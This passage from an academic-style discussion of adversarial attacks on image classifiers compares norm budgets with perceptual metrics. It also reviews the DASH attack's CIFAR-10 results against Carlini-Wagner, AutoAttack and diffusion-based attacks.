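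Norms have practical advantages over these measures. They can be computed exactly, an attack can project onto a norm budget, and a proof can cover every perturbation within that budget. LPIPS depends on a neural network, which may have adversarial examples of its own. A norm budget can also be useful even though it doesn't model human vision. If a dog still looks like a dog after each pixel changes by 2/255, a classifier that labels it a cat is wrong, even if someone could spot the change.

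Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, tried to get the benefits of both by building a perceptual attack from norm-based ones. DASH runs ten attacks, including PGD, FAB and the Carlini and Wagner attack, and takes a weighted average of their images. It passes the result to a second stage and then a third, each with its own weights. Training adjusts only the weights, to minimise

1.3 · p_y + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

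where p_y is the model's confidence in the correct label. These are some of the results for a robust CIFAR-10 model by Cui and colleagues, with SSIM multiplied by 100. DiffAttack and AdvAD are perceptual attacks that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

| Attack | Success | Success after JPEG compression | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
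|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.80% | 99.80% | 93.21 | 0.0161 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.80% | 67.68% | 95.39 | 0.0206 |
| DiffAttack | 82.80% | 82.50% | 81.36 | 0.0404 |
| AutoAttack | 78.42% | 77.34% | 86.88 | 0.0273 |
| AdvAD | 66.80% | 67.20% | 83.11 | 0.0265 |

DASH did much better than the two perceptual attacks. Its lead over the Carlini and Wagner attack is less clear, because that attack succeeded equally often before compression and had a better SSIM. Nafi and colleagues explain that the Carlini and Wagner loss stops lowering the model's confidence once the label is wrong, while theirs continues. Raising κ would make the older attack continue too, and might have helped its images fool the model after JPEG compression.

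AutoAttack's result suggests that the perturbations in this table were unusually large. Scionis and colleagues tested what is probably the same model, and it kept 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so at most about a third of the attacks succeeded. A success rate of 78% would need much larger perturbations. DASH allows its ℓ∞ attacks 7/255 at each stage, and its changes can add up across stages. On a CIFAR-100 model, adding a second stage raised the success rate from 72.85% to 100% but lowered SSIM from 98.48 to 94.59.

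Nafi and colleagues note that an attack cannot clip an image to an exact SSIM or LPIPS budget. They do not report the norms of DASH's perturbations alongside these scores, so its success rates are hard to compare with those of standard attacks.

Combining two norms can also make changes less conspicuous while keeping exact limits on their size. When Shirian and colleagues capped Auto-PGD's changes at 4/255 on ImageNet, the median LPIPS distance fell by about 68%. They did not ask people to compare the images and do not claim the capped changes are invisible.
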